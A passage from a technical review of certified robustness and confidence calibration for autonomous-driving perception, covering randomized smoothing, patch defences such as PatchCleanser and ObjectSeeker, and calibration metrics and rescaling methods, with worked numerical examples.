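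Chiang and colleagues introduced median smoothing to avoid this. Their proof reduces the edge's position to a yes-or-no question, whether the edge lies to the left of pixel c. If the answer is yes for 15.9% of the noisy copies, a perturbation of size σ can raise that share to at most 50%, because Φ⁻¹(0.159) = −1. The median therefore cannot fall below c. The same argument with the 84.1st percentile gives the upper limit. If these percentiles are at 636 and 645 pixels, the median edge stays between them.

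For a perturbation of size ε, the limits are the percentiles Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ). Chiang and colleagues chose ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, which gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. They used 2,000 noisy copies per image and required 99.999% confidence in each limit, so their lower limit is roughly the 100th smallest output instead of the 150th, which would be the natural estimate of the 7.5th percentile.

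The method must match boxes across noisy runs before taking medians. If one run misses the first of three pedestrians, the second moves to first place in the list, and the median mixes the box edges of different people. Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes by location and divide them into bins by class and by position on a 3 by 3 grid, so that missing a dog does not affect the boxes around cars. They fill empty places with infinity and treat the class as a fifth coordinate, certifying the class only if its lower and upper limits are equal.

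The method computes its certificate after non-maximum suppression, so the certificate applies to the final list of boxes. To find the lowest possible IoU with the true box, it checks all 16 combinations of the four edges' extreme positions.

The test of the method used 5,000 everyday photographs from the MS-COCO dataset and measured average precision (AP), which combines the share of reported boxes that are correct with the share of real objects found. YOLOv3 scored 48.7% before smoothing and 32.0% after it, and its certified score was 4.2%. Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN scored higher than YOLOv3 before smoothing, but their certified scores were lower, at 1.7% and 1.5%.

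The certificates probably understate robustness. When Chiang and colleagues attacked their best smoothed detector, its recall (the share of real objects found) fell by only 1.1%. A stronger attack might do more damage, but the gap between 32.0% and 4.2% comes at least partly from loose bounds. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the certified scores are still far below what real applications require.

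### Turning or moving the car ahead

When the car ahead starts to turn, thousands of pixels and LiDAR points change together, and the total change is far too large to fit within a ball of radius 0.58. *COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) certifies detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR against rotations of the car ahead by up to 30 degrees in either direction and, separately, against changes in its distance between 10 and 15 m.

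For rotation, the calculation has four steps:

1. Simulate the scene at angles 0.1 degrees apart.
2. Measure the l2 distance between the images at neighbouring angles and call the largest one Mx. Do the same for the LiDAR points to get Mp.
3. At each angle, run the detector on 1,000 noisy copies, with noise of standard deviation σx on the pixel values and σp on the point coordinates.
4. Find the detector's confidence at the percentile q = Φ(−√(Mx²/σx² + Mp²/σp²)). The lowest such value over all the angles is the guaranteed median confidence.

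The formula divides each sensor's change by that sensor's noise level because brightness and position have different units. If Mx = 0.15, Mp = 0.20 and both noise levels are 0.25, the square root is 1 and q is 15.9%. If the 15.9th percentile of the confidence is at least 0.8 at every simulated angle, the median confidence is at least 0.8 at every angle in between. A finer grid that halved Mx and Mp would raise q to 30.9%, closer to the median, but would need about twice as many runs.

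The same percentiles give a range for each of the seven numbers that describe a 3D box. The method then divides the smallest possible overlap with the true box by the largest possible union to get a lower bound on IoU.

The result assumes that within a small interval between grid points, no two angles produce inputs further apart than the interval's two ends do. Huang and colleagues say this is hard to prove, so they check it on random pairs of angles instead. Their plots show image distances at six locations within 0.06-degree intervals, which are narrower than the 0.1-degree steps in the certificates. A reflection that appears at an angle inside the interval but not at either end would violate the assumption, as would a similar jump in the LiDAR points, which the plots do not cover.

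The tests used 62 scenes for each kind of change in Town01, a map in the CARLA simulator that also supplied the training data. The camera images were only 64 by 87 pixels. Both noise levels were 0.25 for rotation and 0.5 for distance, and the overall confidence was 95%. A car counted as "detected" if the model's confidence was at least 0.8, and as "located" if the IoU was at least 0.5. With no rotation or shift, all five models detected and located the car in every scene. The table gives the share of scenes that Huang and colleagues could certify.

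| Model | Sensors | Detected, ±10° | Located, ±10° | Detected, ±30° | Located, ±30° | Detected, 10–15 m | Located, 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 88.7% | 100% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | Both | 100% | 0% | Unclear | 0% | 85.5% | 0% |

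The published value for the unclear entry is 99.71%, which must be a misprint because no whole number of scenes out of 62 gives that percentage. A certified share should also never exceed the share observed under attack, which was 93.55% for the same model in simulation.

For rotations of up to 30 degrees, the best detection result and the best location result come from different models. FocalsConv has certified detection in every scene but certified location in none, while CLOCs has certified detection in 50.0% of scenes and certified location in 53.2%. A planner needs the car to be both detected and well located. From the published percentages, CLOCs could achieve both in anywhere from 3% to 50% of scenes.

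MVX-Net's 0% for location is probably due to loose bounds. The simulated attack tested angles 0.01 degrees apart, and the model's boxes passed the IoU test at every angle in all 62 scenes, yet none could be certified. The IoU bound combines the worst values of all seven numbers that define a box, and these may never occur together. The detection certificates for rotation are much tighter, and the certified share mostly equals the share observed under attack.

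SECOND's boxes are accurate at small angles, but with noise its confidence falls below the 0.8 threshold, so its detections don't count. The result might be quite different with Autoware's threshold of 0.35.

Huang and colleagues conclude that fusion models are more robust than models with one sensor, and that the way a model combines its sensors matters. The table supports the second claim more clearly. MonoCon, which uses only a camera, beats CLOCs on detection at 30 degrees, and FocalsConv loses all its certificates when the distance changes. Attackers have also fooled cameras and LiDAR at the same time, so adding a second sensor does not guarantee robustness.

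### Moving the camera

A bump in the road or a loose mounting can move the camera while the scene stays the same. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, add noise to the camera's position and angle rather than to the image's pixels. Their method generates an image of the scene from each random camera position and averages the class probabilities across these images. The certified radius is then a distance or an angle, so it doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

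For movement along one axis, the radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where pB is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up class. If σ is 10 cm, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, the camera can move by 23 cm in either direction. For a combination of movements and a rotation about a fixed axis, the method divides each by its own noise level, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. A movement of 10 cm together with a rotation of 7 degrees, at noise levels of 10 cm and 7 degrees, gives √2 = 1.41. This is below the limit of 2.33 for the same probabilities, so the certificate covers it.

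Hu and colleagues tested this on MetaRoom, the simulated indoor scene that also appears in the verification competition. Each test image shows one of 20 objects on a table. With 1,000 noisy camera positions per image and 99% confidence, a ResNet-50 classifier reached a certified accuracy of:

- 81.7% for movements of up to 10 cm towards or away from the object
- 70.8% for movements of up to 5 cm sideways
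- 88.3% for rotations of up to 7 degrees around the viewing direction
- 96.7% for left or right turns of up to 2.5 degrees

The 10 cm range is ten thousand times the smallest movement in PyRAT's proofs for the same benchmark, but the guarantee for it is weaker than PyRAT's because it is probabilistic and applies only to the smoothed classifier.

Hu and colleagues also used a camera on a robot arm to photograph six objects from 114 positions in total. Smoothing with only 10 noisy samples raised the worst-case accuracy by 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the direction of movement, and the largest gain amounts to four images. They did not compute certificates in this experiment.

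The main obstacle to using this method on the road is that it needs a 3D model of the scene. Hu and colleagues reconstructed the whole room with points 2.5 mm apart, and they note that such a model may be hard to obtain. A stored map would also lack the moving people and vehicles on a street. The certified distances suit vibration and mounting errors rather than the car's own motion, since a car at 50 km/h travels 10 cm in about 7 milliseconds. So far, the method has certified only classifiers, not detectors.

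### Noise on a pedestrian's recorded path

Later in the chain, a trajectory predictor may receive only eight past positions of a pedestrian, or 16 numbers, instead of millions of pixel values. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to the recorded positions of the pedestrian and her neighbours, and checks for each noisy copy whether the predicted path lies within a chosen distance s of the path she actually took. If p is a lower bound on the probability that it does, the radius is again σΦ⁻¹(p).

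Here the radius is in metres. For one pedestrian outside a hotel, with a noise level of σ = 0.3 m and an allowed error of s = 2 m, the certified radius was 0.73 m for two of the four predictors. That covers an error of up to 26 cm in each of her eight positions if her neighbours' positions are exact. A radius of 0.73 m is almost the largest that 1,000 noisy copies can certify at this noise level. The other two predictors, AgentFormer and MemoNet, got no certificate until s was raised to 3 m.

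Those results require all but a small share of the predicted paths to be close to the truth. A weaker version requires only the best of 20 predicted paths to be close. Zhang and colleagues tested the weaker version on 500 samples from two sets of pedestrian recordings, with 10,000 noisy copies of each sample. On ETH/UCY, the set measured in metres, raising σ to 1 m increased MemoNet's average error from 0.21 to 0.59 m and AgentFormer's from 0.28 to 0.41 m. Trajectron++'s error fell slightly, from 0.29 to 0.26 m, perhaps because the method removes some outliers by grouping similar predictions.

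A moving car cannot compute either certificate, because both compare the prediction with the pedestrian's true future path. The best-of-20 version is also less useful for planning because the planner does not know which of the 20 paths is best. An average error of 2 m can also put a pedestrian's predicted path in the road instead of on the pavement.

*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) computes limits that are more useful to a planner because they do not depend on the true future. The smoothed prediction is guaranteed to stay within them when the input changes by up to R, so a planner could treat the whole region between them as occupied. More noise makes this region smaller but the prediction less accurate, and with unlimited noise the predictor would give every pedestrian the same path.

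### The cost of each frame

Each noisy copy needs its own run of the network, called a forward pass. At ten frames a second, the 2,000 copies that Chiang and colleagues used would require 20,000 passes a second for each camera. If each pass takes 10 milliseconds and the passes run one after another, a single frame takes 20 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 278 m. Graphics processors can run many copies in parallel, but the total computation is still 2,000 times that of the original detector.

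Using fewer copies weakens the certificate. The table shows the best case for a classifier, when every copy gives the same answer, with σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on pA | Certified radius | Time at 10 ms per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.0007 | 0.1 s |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 | 1 s |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 | 10 s |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 | 100 s |

The model could process ten noisy copies of the input between two frames, but even if it gave the same answer for all ten, the certified radius would be close to zero. At ten certificates a second, a 0.1% chance of error per certificate means that up to 36 certificates an hour, on average, could overstate the radius. Reducing that chance to 0.001% requires more copies for the same radius.

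Engineers can compute the certificates before release instead, as Huang and colleagues propose for COMMIT. Each scene with a rotating car needs 600,000 passes, which take about 1 hour 40 minutes at 10 milliseconds per pass. They describe running the smoothed model afterwards as efficient, but the car must combine several noisy copies of every frame, and the median over a handful of copies can differ from the certified median. A certificate for a simulated scene also does not apply to a new scene on the road.

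Much of the lost accuracy comes from running networks on noisy images they were not trained to handle. A second network, called a denoiser, can remove most of the noise before the image reaches the detector. The guarantee still holds because the theory treats the two networks together as one black box. In tests by Chiang and colleagues, the denoiser raised YOLOv3's ordinary score from 9.5% to 32.0% and its certified score from 0.4% to 4.2%. The denoiser also adds computing time to every pass.

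Another remedy is to train the network on noisy inputs. When Hu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with random camera movements, its certified accuracy for sideways movement rose from 50.8% to 70.8%. Neither remedy reduces the number of noisy copies needed. Huang and colleagues cite separate research on that problem, including a 2022 method by Horváth and colleagues that makes the answers vary less from copy to copy.

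Smoothing takes the least computation when inputs are small. A thousand noisy copies of a 32 by 32 pixel sign contain about 3.1 million values, not much more than one 1280 by 720 camera image. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of values, smoothing a sign classifier would take roughly as long as running a similar network once on the full image.

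## Guarantees against stickers and printed patches

A sticker changes few pixels but can change them completely, so it falls far outside the small balls that the earlier certificates cover. On a 32 by 32 pixel crop of a traffic sign, a 5 by 5 pixel sticker can have an l2 size 15 times the radius of 0.58 in the smoothing example. A ball large enough to contain the sticker would also contain images in which every value shifts by 40 grey levels, so a network would have to withstand far more than stickers to be certified.

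Patch certificates therefore use a different perturbation set. The attacker can place a square of a given size anywhere in the image and fill it with any pixel values, but cannot change pixels outside it. A 5 by 5 pixel sticker has 784 possible positions in the crop. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) certifies image classifiers over this set by blanking out parts of the image and comparing the resulting predictions.

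### Nine masks on a stop sign

A mask here is a blank square. PatchCleanser needs a set of masks in which at least one hides the whole sticker, wherever the sticker lies. If neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, a sticker p pixels wide always fits inside one of them when each mask is at least

m = p + s − 1

pixels wide. For a 5-pixel sticker and three mask positions in each direction, s is 10 and m is 14. The masks start at pixels 0, 10 and 18 across and down, which makes nine masks.

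To certify a clean image of a stop sign, engineers run the classifier with each mask alone and with every pair of masks, which takes 9 + 36 = 45 forward passes. If all 45 predictions are "stop sign", no 5 by 5 sticker can change PatchCleanser's prediction.

Suppose an attacker puts a sticker in the top left corner, and the unprotected network now reads the sign as "speed limit 80". PatchCleanser proceeds as follows:

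1. It runs the classifier on the nine masked images. The top-left mask hides the sticker, so that image is identical to a masked clean image and the answer is "stop sign". The attacker may control the other eight answers, but can never get all nine to agree on a wrong label.
2. If eight answers are "speed limit 80" and one is "stop sign", it tests the minority answer by adding each of the other masks to the image that produced it. The sticker is already gone, so all eight new images match images from the certification and all eight answers are "stop sign". PatchCleanser returns that label.
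3. A cleverer sticker might also make the image with the central mask read "give way". Adding the top-left mask to that image removes the sticker and brings back "stop sign". The answers now conflict, so PatchCleanser rejects "give way".

An untouched sign usually needs nine passes, the attacked sign in step 2 needs 17, and no image needs more than 45. Unlike smoothing, the method draws no random samples, so the certificate has no failure probability.

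The main drawback is that the masks hide much of the crop. One 14 by 14 pixel mask covers 19% of it, and two can cover 38%. A 6 by 6 grid shrinks each mask to 9 by 9 pixels, or 8% of the crop, but raises the total number of single masks and pairs to 666.

### From photographs to traffic signs

Xiang and colleagues used 36 masks in their main tests of PatchCleanser. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, their best model reached 83.9% accuracy on clean images, compared with 84.8% without the defence. Its certified accuracy was 62.1% for a square patch covering 2% of the image, while the best earlier method reached 26.0%. On CIFAR-10, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image, PatchCleanser certified 89.1% of images, compared with 30.8% for an earlier defence that used interval bound propagation.

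Each ImageNet image took 0.67 seconds to process, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 9 m. Using fewer masks cut the time to 0.08 seconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%.

Traffic signs are much harder to certify. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to 2,000 images of German signs, with 36 masks and a 2.4% patch. PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of the images with a normally trained ResNet-50 and 1.7% with a smaller network. Masks near the border did little harm to the smaller network, but each of the four central masks raised its error rate to 50–59%. PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs with this network, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits.

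Saxena and colleagues then trained both networks on images with random pairs of the same masks. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.5% for the smaller network, but ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images with the defence running fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The improvement probably looks larger than it should, because the networks in the original PatchCleanser tests were already trained on partly covered images and the 4.8% baseline was not.

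The retrained ResNet-50 with the defence was right 85.7% of the time when the signs were attacked with computer-generated patches. The patches targeted the undefended network, so an attacker who knows about the masks might do better. However, no single patch of that size can push accuracy on these images below 60.0%.

Training cannot restore information that a mask removes. A stop sign is still red and eight-sided when a mask hides its letters, but a 30 sign and an 80 sign differ by only one digit. Many of the remaining failures may therefore be on speed limit signs, although Saxena and colleagues do not break down the result by type of sign.

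Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) also try to reduce the number of passes. Their method, *CertMask*, uses one round of masks that covers every possible patch position k times, and they claim up to 13.4 percentage points more certified accuracy than PatchCleanser. If the predictions on the masked images disagree, CertMask returns a label that appears exactly k times. This rule needs careful checking, since an attacker who controls the images where the patch is left uncovered might make a wrong label appear k times too. The original PatchCleanser work includes a variant whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of masks, with the same certified accuracy but slightly lower accuracy on clean images.

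### Certificates for an image that may already carry a sticker

The 45 checks require a clean image and its true label, and a moving car may have neither. The car could instead check whether all 45 masked predictions match the network's prediction on the unmasked camera image. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that this check always fails when a sticker has changed the unmasked prediction on a certified image, because the mask that hides the sticker restores the original prediction. PatchCleanser still returns the right label in that case, but the car cannot prove it.

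MRCert solves this by testing combinations of up to four masks. On the nine-mask grid, it tests up to 255 masked images instead of 45. Zhou and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 35.1% on ImageNet images with a 16-pixel patch, a setting in which the leading earlier method failed completely. The certificate shows that the label matches the clean scene's label, assuming the attacker added at most one patch, so if the network misclassifies the clean sign, MRCert can certify the same mistake.

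A weaker guarantee is that the system will raise an alarm whenever a patch changes the answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends such alarms to images that the network misclassifies or whose masked versions get different labels. However, an attacker can trigger the alarm on purpose, so a car that slows down at every alarm would be easy to obstruct. Alarms may also be no easier to certify than correct answers at a useful accuracy. In the PatchCleanser tests, an alarm method called Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images, but when both methods had a clean accuracy of about 84%, it certified roughly the same share as PatchCleanser.

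### Half-images for object detectors

A detector has to find an object before anything can classify it, and a patch may make the detector miss the object. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov et al., 2022) addresses this with masks that do not depend on the patch's size. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image, each dividing it into two parts, and runs the detector on each part with the other blanked out. Including a run on the original image, this takes 121 forward passes.

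If a line across the image misses the patch, blanking out the side that contains the patch removes it, whatever its size. If enough of a pedestrian remains on the other side, the detector can still find her. To remove duplicates, ObjectSeeker then discards a box from a partly blanked image if a box from the full image covers more than 60% of that box's area, and merges the remaining boxes that overlap heavily.

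The attacker controls the full image, so a bad box from there might replace a good one from a half-image. The certificate allows for this. If the detector finds a box in a half-image without the patch, the final list must contain a box with the right label that covers more than

(0.6 × area of the half-image box − its area outside the object) / area of the object

of the object. Suppose a pedestrian fills 40 by 100 pixels and a half-image shows only her left 30 columns. If the detector draws a 30 by 100 box around them, the guaranteed share is 0.6 × 3,000 / 4,000 = 45%. To certify her, the method needs a suitable half-image for every allowed position of the patch.

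Certified recall is the share of all labelled objects that pass this test. The table shows results for a square patch covering 1% of the image, on two sets of everyday photographs, VOC and COCO. The average precision figures are for clean images. Xiang and colleagues set the detectors to find 80% of objects in clean VOC images and 60% in clean COCO images, so certified recall cannot exceed those figures.

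| Dataset | Detector | Average precision, undefended | Average precision, ObjectSeeker | Certified recall, patch far away | Certified recall, patch close | Certified recall, patch on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | YOLOR | 94.3% | 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| VOC | Swin | 93.9% | 92.6% | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| COCO | YOLOR | 70.3% | 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| COCO | Swin | 69.6% | 68.9% | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |

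"Far away" means more than a tenth of the image away from the object. The last column matters most for a sticker on a sign or a print on a shirt. It also equals the certified recall when the attacker may put the patch anywhere. Even the best detector in that column leaves more than three quarters of the objects without a guarantee.

Some of those objects are impossible to certify because a patch can hide nearly all of them. In a 1280 by 720 image, a 1% patch is 96 pixels square and could hide almost all of the 40 by 100 pixel pedestrian. In COCO, 47.2% of objects are smaller than the patch. A print on the pedestrian's shirt could not cover that much of her, so the last column may understate the protection against small prints.

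Newer work has helped detectors less than classifiers. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to networks that name several objects in an image but do not draw boxes around them. *DisPatch* (2025) uses an image generator to replace patches with harmless content. It defends detectors well against the particular attacks used in tests, but a stronger attack might still succeed.

### Finding the object with the wrong box

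In the table's certified recalls, an object counts as detected if a reported box with the right label overlaps it at all. A box around the whole image would count, as would one covering only a pedestrian's arm. Either box would show a planner that someone is there but might not show which part of the road to avoid.

A second version of ObjectSeeker guarantees an IoU above 0.5, but only for patches far from the object. With YOLOR, its certified recall is 48.3% on VOC and 37.8% on COCO. ObjectSeeker has no IoU guarantee for patches on or near the object. Requiring the box to cover a larger share of the object sharply reduces certified recall for patches on the object.

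Neither version limits false detections. ObjectSeeker keeps boxes that have no counterpart in the full image, so if a patch creates a false pedestrian in one half-image, that detection may reach the final list, and the planner might then brake unnecessarily.

### Patch size, number and distance

PatchCleanser's guarantee holds only for patches up to an assumed maximum size. With 9-pixel masks spaced 5 pixels apart, a 6-pixel sticker can be placed where no single mask fully covers it, and the proof no longer holds. Engineers can assume a larger patch and use larger masks, but these hide more of the sign. On ImageNet, certified accuracy falls to 46.1% for a patch covering 8% of the image and 20.5% for one covering a quarter of it.

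Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches, which Xiang and colleagues tested on 500 ImageNet images. Allowing any rectangle of up to 1% of the image, instead of only a square, cut certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two 1% squares, compared with 63.2% against a single 2% square. To certify against two patches, the method must check combinations of up to four masks, and a set of 36 masks has 66,711 such combinations.

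ObjectSeeker's certified recall on VOC fell to 5.1% against two patches that each covered 0.5% of the image and could lie on the object. This figure is an estimate, because Xiang and colleagues checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of patch positions on 200 images.

*Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a 2023 survey of 17 defences by Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, points out that a patch may also grow in the image as the car approaches. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a half-metre print on a shirt is 12.5 pixels wide at 40 m and 50 pixels wide at 10 m. The print covers 1% of a 1280 by 720 image at about 5 m, while a 2 m poster on the back of a lorry covers 1% at 21 m.

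ObjectSeeker can keep the same masks as the patch grows. Its certified recall hardly changes between patch sizes of 1% and 10% of the image if the patch is beside the object, but it declines if the patch is on the object. A sign classifier avoids most of the problem if software first crops the sign and scales it to a fixed size, since the sticker then covers the same share of the crop at every distance. However, the sticker may also fool the detector that supplies the crop, and PatchCleanser's certificate does not cover that step.

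## Whether a detector's stated confidence matches its error rate

A planner that receives a pedestrian detection with a score of 0.9 needs an estimate of how often the detector is wrong on ordinary frames, which a robustness certificate doesn't give. Calibration research measures how far such scores are from the detector's actual accuracy and tries to correct the scores.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that a 110-layer network had an average confidence well above its accuracy, while an old 5-layer network was close to calibrated. Their main measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

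ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |share correct − average confidence|.

Suppose a detector outputs 200 boxes with confidence 0.9 and 800 with confidence 0.2, and 160 boxes in each bin are correct. The first bin's accuracy is 0.8, which is 0.1 below its confidence. The second bin's accuracy is 0.2, which matches its confidence. Weighting each gap by the bin's share of all boxes gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.02.

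The many low-scoring boxes dilute the error in the high-scoring ones, a drawback that *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) also notes. With Autoware's cut-off of 0.35, only the 200 high-scoring boxes remain and the ECE rises fivefold to 0.1, although the detector is the same. The choice of threshold can also change how detectors rank. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (2024), Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues compared five detectors on COCO photographs and found that RS R-CNN had the worst calibration at the customary threshold of 0.3 and the best at 0.7. They argue that researchers should measure calibration on the boxes a detector would output in use.

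### What counts as a correct box

The usual version of expected calibration error (ECE) for detectors is D-ECE, which compares the confidence of a group of boxes with the share that are correct. A box is correct if it has the right class and matches a real object, often with an IoU of at least 0.5. At that threshold, D-ECE counts a box with an IoU of 0.51 as fully correct but one with 0.49 as fully wrong. Location-aware ECE (LaECE), from *Towards Building Self Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), compares the confidence with the share correct multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. Suppose a detector gives 200 boxes a confidence of 0.9, and 160 of them are correct with an average IoU of 0.75. Under D-ECE the confidence should be 0.8, a gap of 0.1. Under LaECE it should be 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, a gap of 0.3.

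*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) adapts LaECE to 3D boxes by using the distance between centres. A box whose centre is d metres from the true one counts as 1 − d/2, and a box more than 2 m away counts as zero. The score therefore combines whether an object exists with how well its box is placed, so 0.5 could mean an uncertain detection of a pedestrian or a certain one with a badly placed box. If a planner receives a separate existence probability and position covariance, as Autoware's does, it is probably better to check the probability with D-ECE and the covariance separately.

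Averaging can also hide errors that depend on a box's position or size. Suppose 100 of the 200 boxes at 0.9 are close to the car and 98 of those are correct, while the other 100 are far away and only 62 are correct. The scores are slightly too low for near objects and much too high for distant ones, but the bin's gap is still 0.1. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) therefore measures calibration by box position and size as well as by score.

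### Objects that were never reported

A cut-off of 0.35 removes all 800 low-scoring boxes in the example, including 160 correct ones, and the ECE is then computed only on the boxes that remain. If engineers calibrate the scores before applying the cut-off, they can at least estimate how many correct boxes it removes, by multiplying the 800 boxes by their calibrated score of 0.2 to get 160. But correcting the scores cannot recover an object for which the network proposes no box, because that object has no score.

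*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that detectors don't give the probability that a region is empty, which a planner needs to know before driving into it. Using the detectors' scores as a substitute gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.99 for regions of one size. A simple correction reduced this to 0.002 but left the error about as large as before for regions of other sizes.

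A detector whose score threshold was set on daytime images can miss many more objects at night. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) chose a threshold for YOLOv8x on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a set of dashcam recordings, to keep misses to no more than 20% of objects on average. At night, the same threshold missed 28% to 36%. Lowering it enough to meet the 20% limit produced between 43 and 117 false boxes per image. They also summarise an older test in which a Faster R-CNN detector, moved to a new driving dataset, missed 58% of objects, although only 13% of its reported boxes were false. Scores of around 0.87 on those boxes would have been well calibrated despite the missed objects.

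### Four ways to estimate uncertainty

The cheapest method is to have the network predict a variance σ² for each box coordinate. In training, the loss for one coordinate is

error² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ².

The first term penalises a σ that is too small for the error, and the second penalises a large σ. For an error of 2 m, the loss is 7.3 if σ is 0.5 m, 1.2 if σ is 2 m and 2.3 if σ is 10 m. The network therefore learns a σ close to its typical error on similar inputs. Predicting σ takes one forward pass and a slightly larger output layer.

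Predicted variances capture aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the measurements. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that these variances correlate with occlusion, distance and image quality, but also that the raw values are typically miscalibrated. The variance is no more reliable than the predicted box when an object is unlike anything in the training data.

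Ensembles address that gap by comparing several separately trained networks, so they can capture epistemic uncertainty (from a lack of training data) as well as noise. Computing time and memory use grow with the number of networks. *OCCUQ* (Heidrich, Beemelmanns et al., 2025) measured both for an occupancy network, which divides the space around the car into cubes and labels each one as empty or as part of a type of object. One network took 0.42 seconds per frame and 7.1 GB of memory, while five took 2.11 seconds and 35.5 GB.

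Dropout sampling, also called Monte Carlo dropout, runs a single network several times, switching off a random selection of neurons each time, and treats the spread of the outputs mainly as epistemic uncertainty. In Heidrich and colleagues' tests, five passes took 2.11 seconds, the same as the ensemble, but used only 7.1 GB.

Evidential networks are designed to estimate both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass. In the common version for classification, the network outputs an evidence value e for each of K classes. The probability of a class is (e + 1)/(total evidence + K), and the uncertainty is K/(total evidence + K). With three classes and evidence of 8, 1 and 0, the top class has a probability of 9/12 = 0.75 and the uncertainty is 0.25. With no evidence, each class has a probability of one third and the uncertainty is 1. However, the network learns how much evidence to output from its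 training data, so it may still output high evidence for an unfamiliar object.

Another option is to measure how far the network's internal features are from those it produced on the training data. Heidrich and colleagues' version added only 0.03 seconds per frame. Given one clean scene and one with simulated fog, snow or a similar fault, it assigned higher uncertainty to the faulty scene 80% of the time, compared with 70% for the five-network ensemble. When only the front camera was faulty and they compared regions instead of whole scenes, the figure fell to 58%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

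### Rescaling after training

Engineers can use held-out examples to correct a trained network's scores without changing the network. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommend, converts each probability p to a logit, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), divides it by a constant T and converts the result back to a probability. Lowering 0.9 to the correct 0.8 in the example requires a T of about 1.6. But the same T raises the scores of 0.2, which were already right, to 0.29. It also lifts a box scored at 0.3 over Autoware's cut-off of 0.35 unless engineers adjust the cut-off too.

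Engineers choose the temperature T that makes the held-out labels most likely, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes. Scaling by T doesn't change the order of the scores, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same. Platt scaling adds a second constant, which shifts all the logits up or down.

Isotonic regression replaces the formula with a step function that never decreases. Suppose equal numbers of boxes have scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the shares of correct boxes at those scores are 0.50, 0.66, 0.60 and 0.80. Because the share falls from 0.66 to 0.60, the method replaces both values with their average, 0.63. It can adjust the confidence of boxes scored 0.9 without changing that of boxes scored 0.2, but it needs more data. For the ten object classes in Beemelmanns and colleagues' LiDAR detector, temperature scaling had 10 fitted parameters and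 isotonic regression had 1,364.

Both methods depend on held-out images that resemble the images the detector will see in use. Kuzucu and colleagues tested this with Deformable DETR, whose D-ECE on COCO was 12.8% before any correction. Isotonic regression reduced the D-ECE to 1.3% when fitted to other COCO images, but raised it to 14.2% when fitted to images from a different collection.

Engineers can also rescale predicted variances. If a detector's errors are typically twice the predicted σ, doubling σ keeps a planner from underestimating collision risk. *Overcoming the Limitations of Localization Uncertainty* (2023) found that isotonic regression worked better than a single factor on two driving datasets, especially with a separate curve for each coordinate and class. However, *Can We Trust You?* (2019) notes that the resulting distribution is no longer normal, which makes it awkward to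 use in a Kalman filter, a common tool for tracking objects from frame to frame.

### Darkness, fog and a new city

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested these corrections on two detectors, the camera-based PETR and a LiDAR detector based on SECOND. They used nuScenes, a set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore with ten object classes. To test changed conditions, they used versions of the recordings altered by computer at three levels of severity. They also trained and calibrated a version of PETR on the Boston recordings and tested it on those from Singapore.

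The table gives PETR's D-ECE, averaged over 12 score thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60, with a separate correction for each class. The last column adds a measure of how unusual the network's internal features are for each object.

| Condition | No correction | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Isotonic regression with feature check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 8.6% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
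| Simulated darkness | Not reported | 11.2% | 8.4% | 6.5% |
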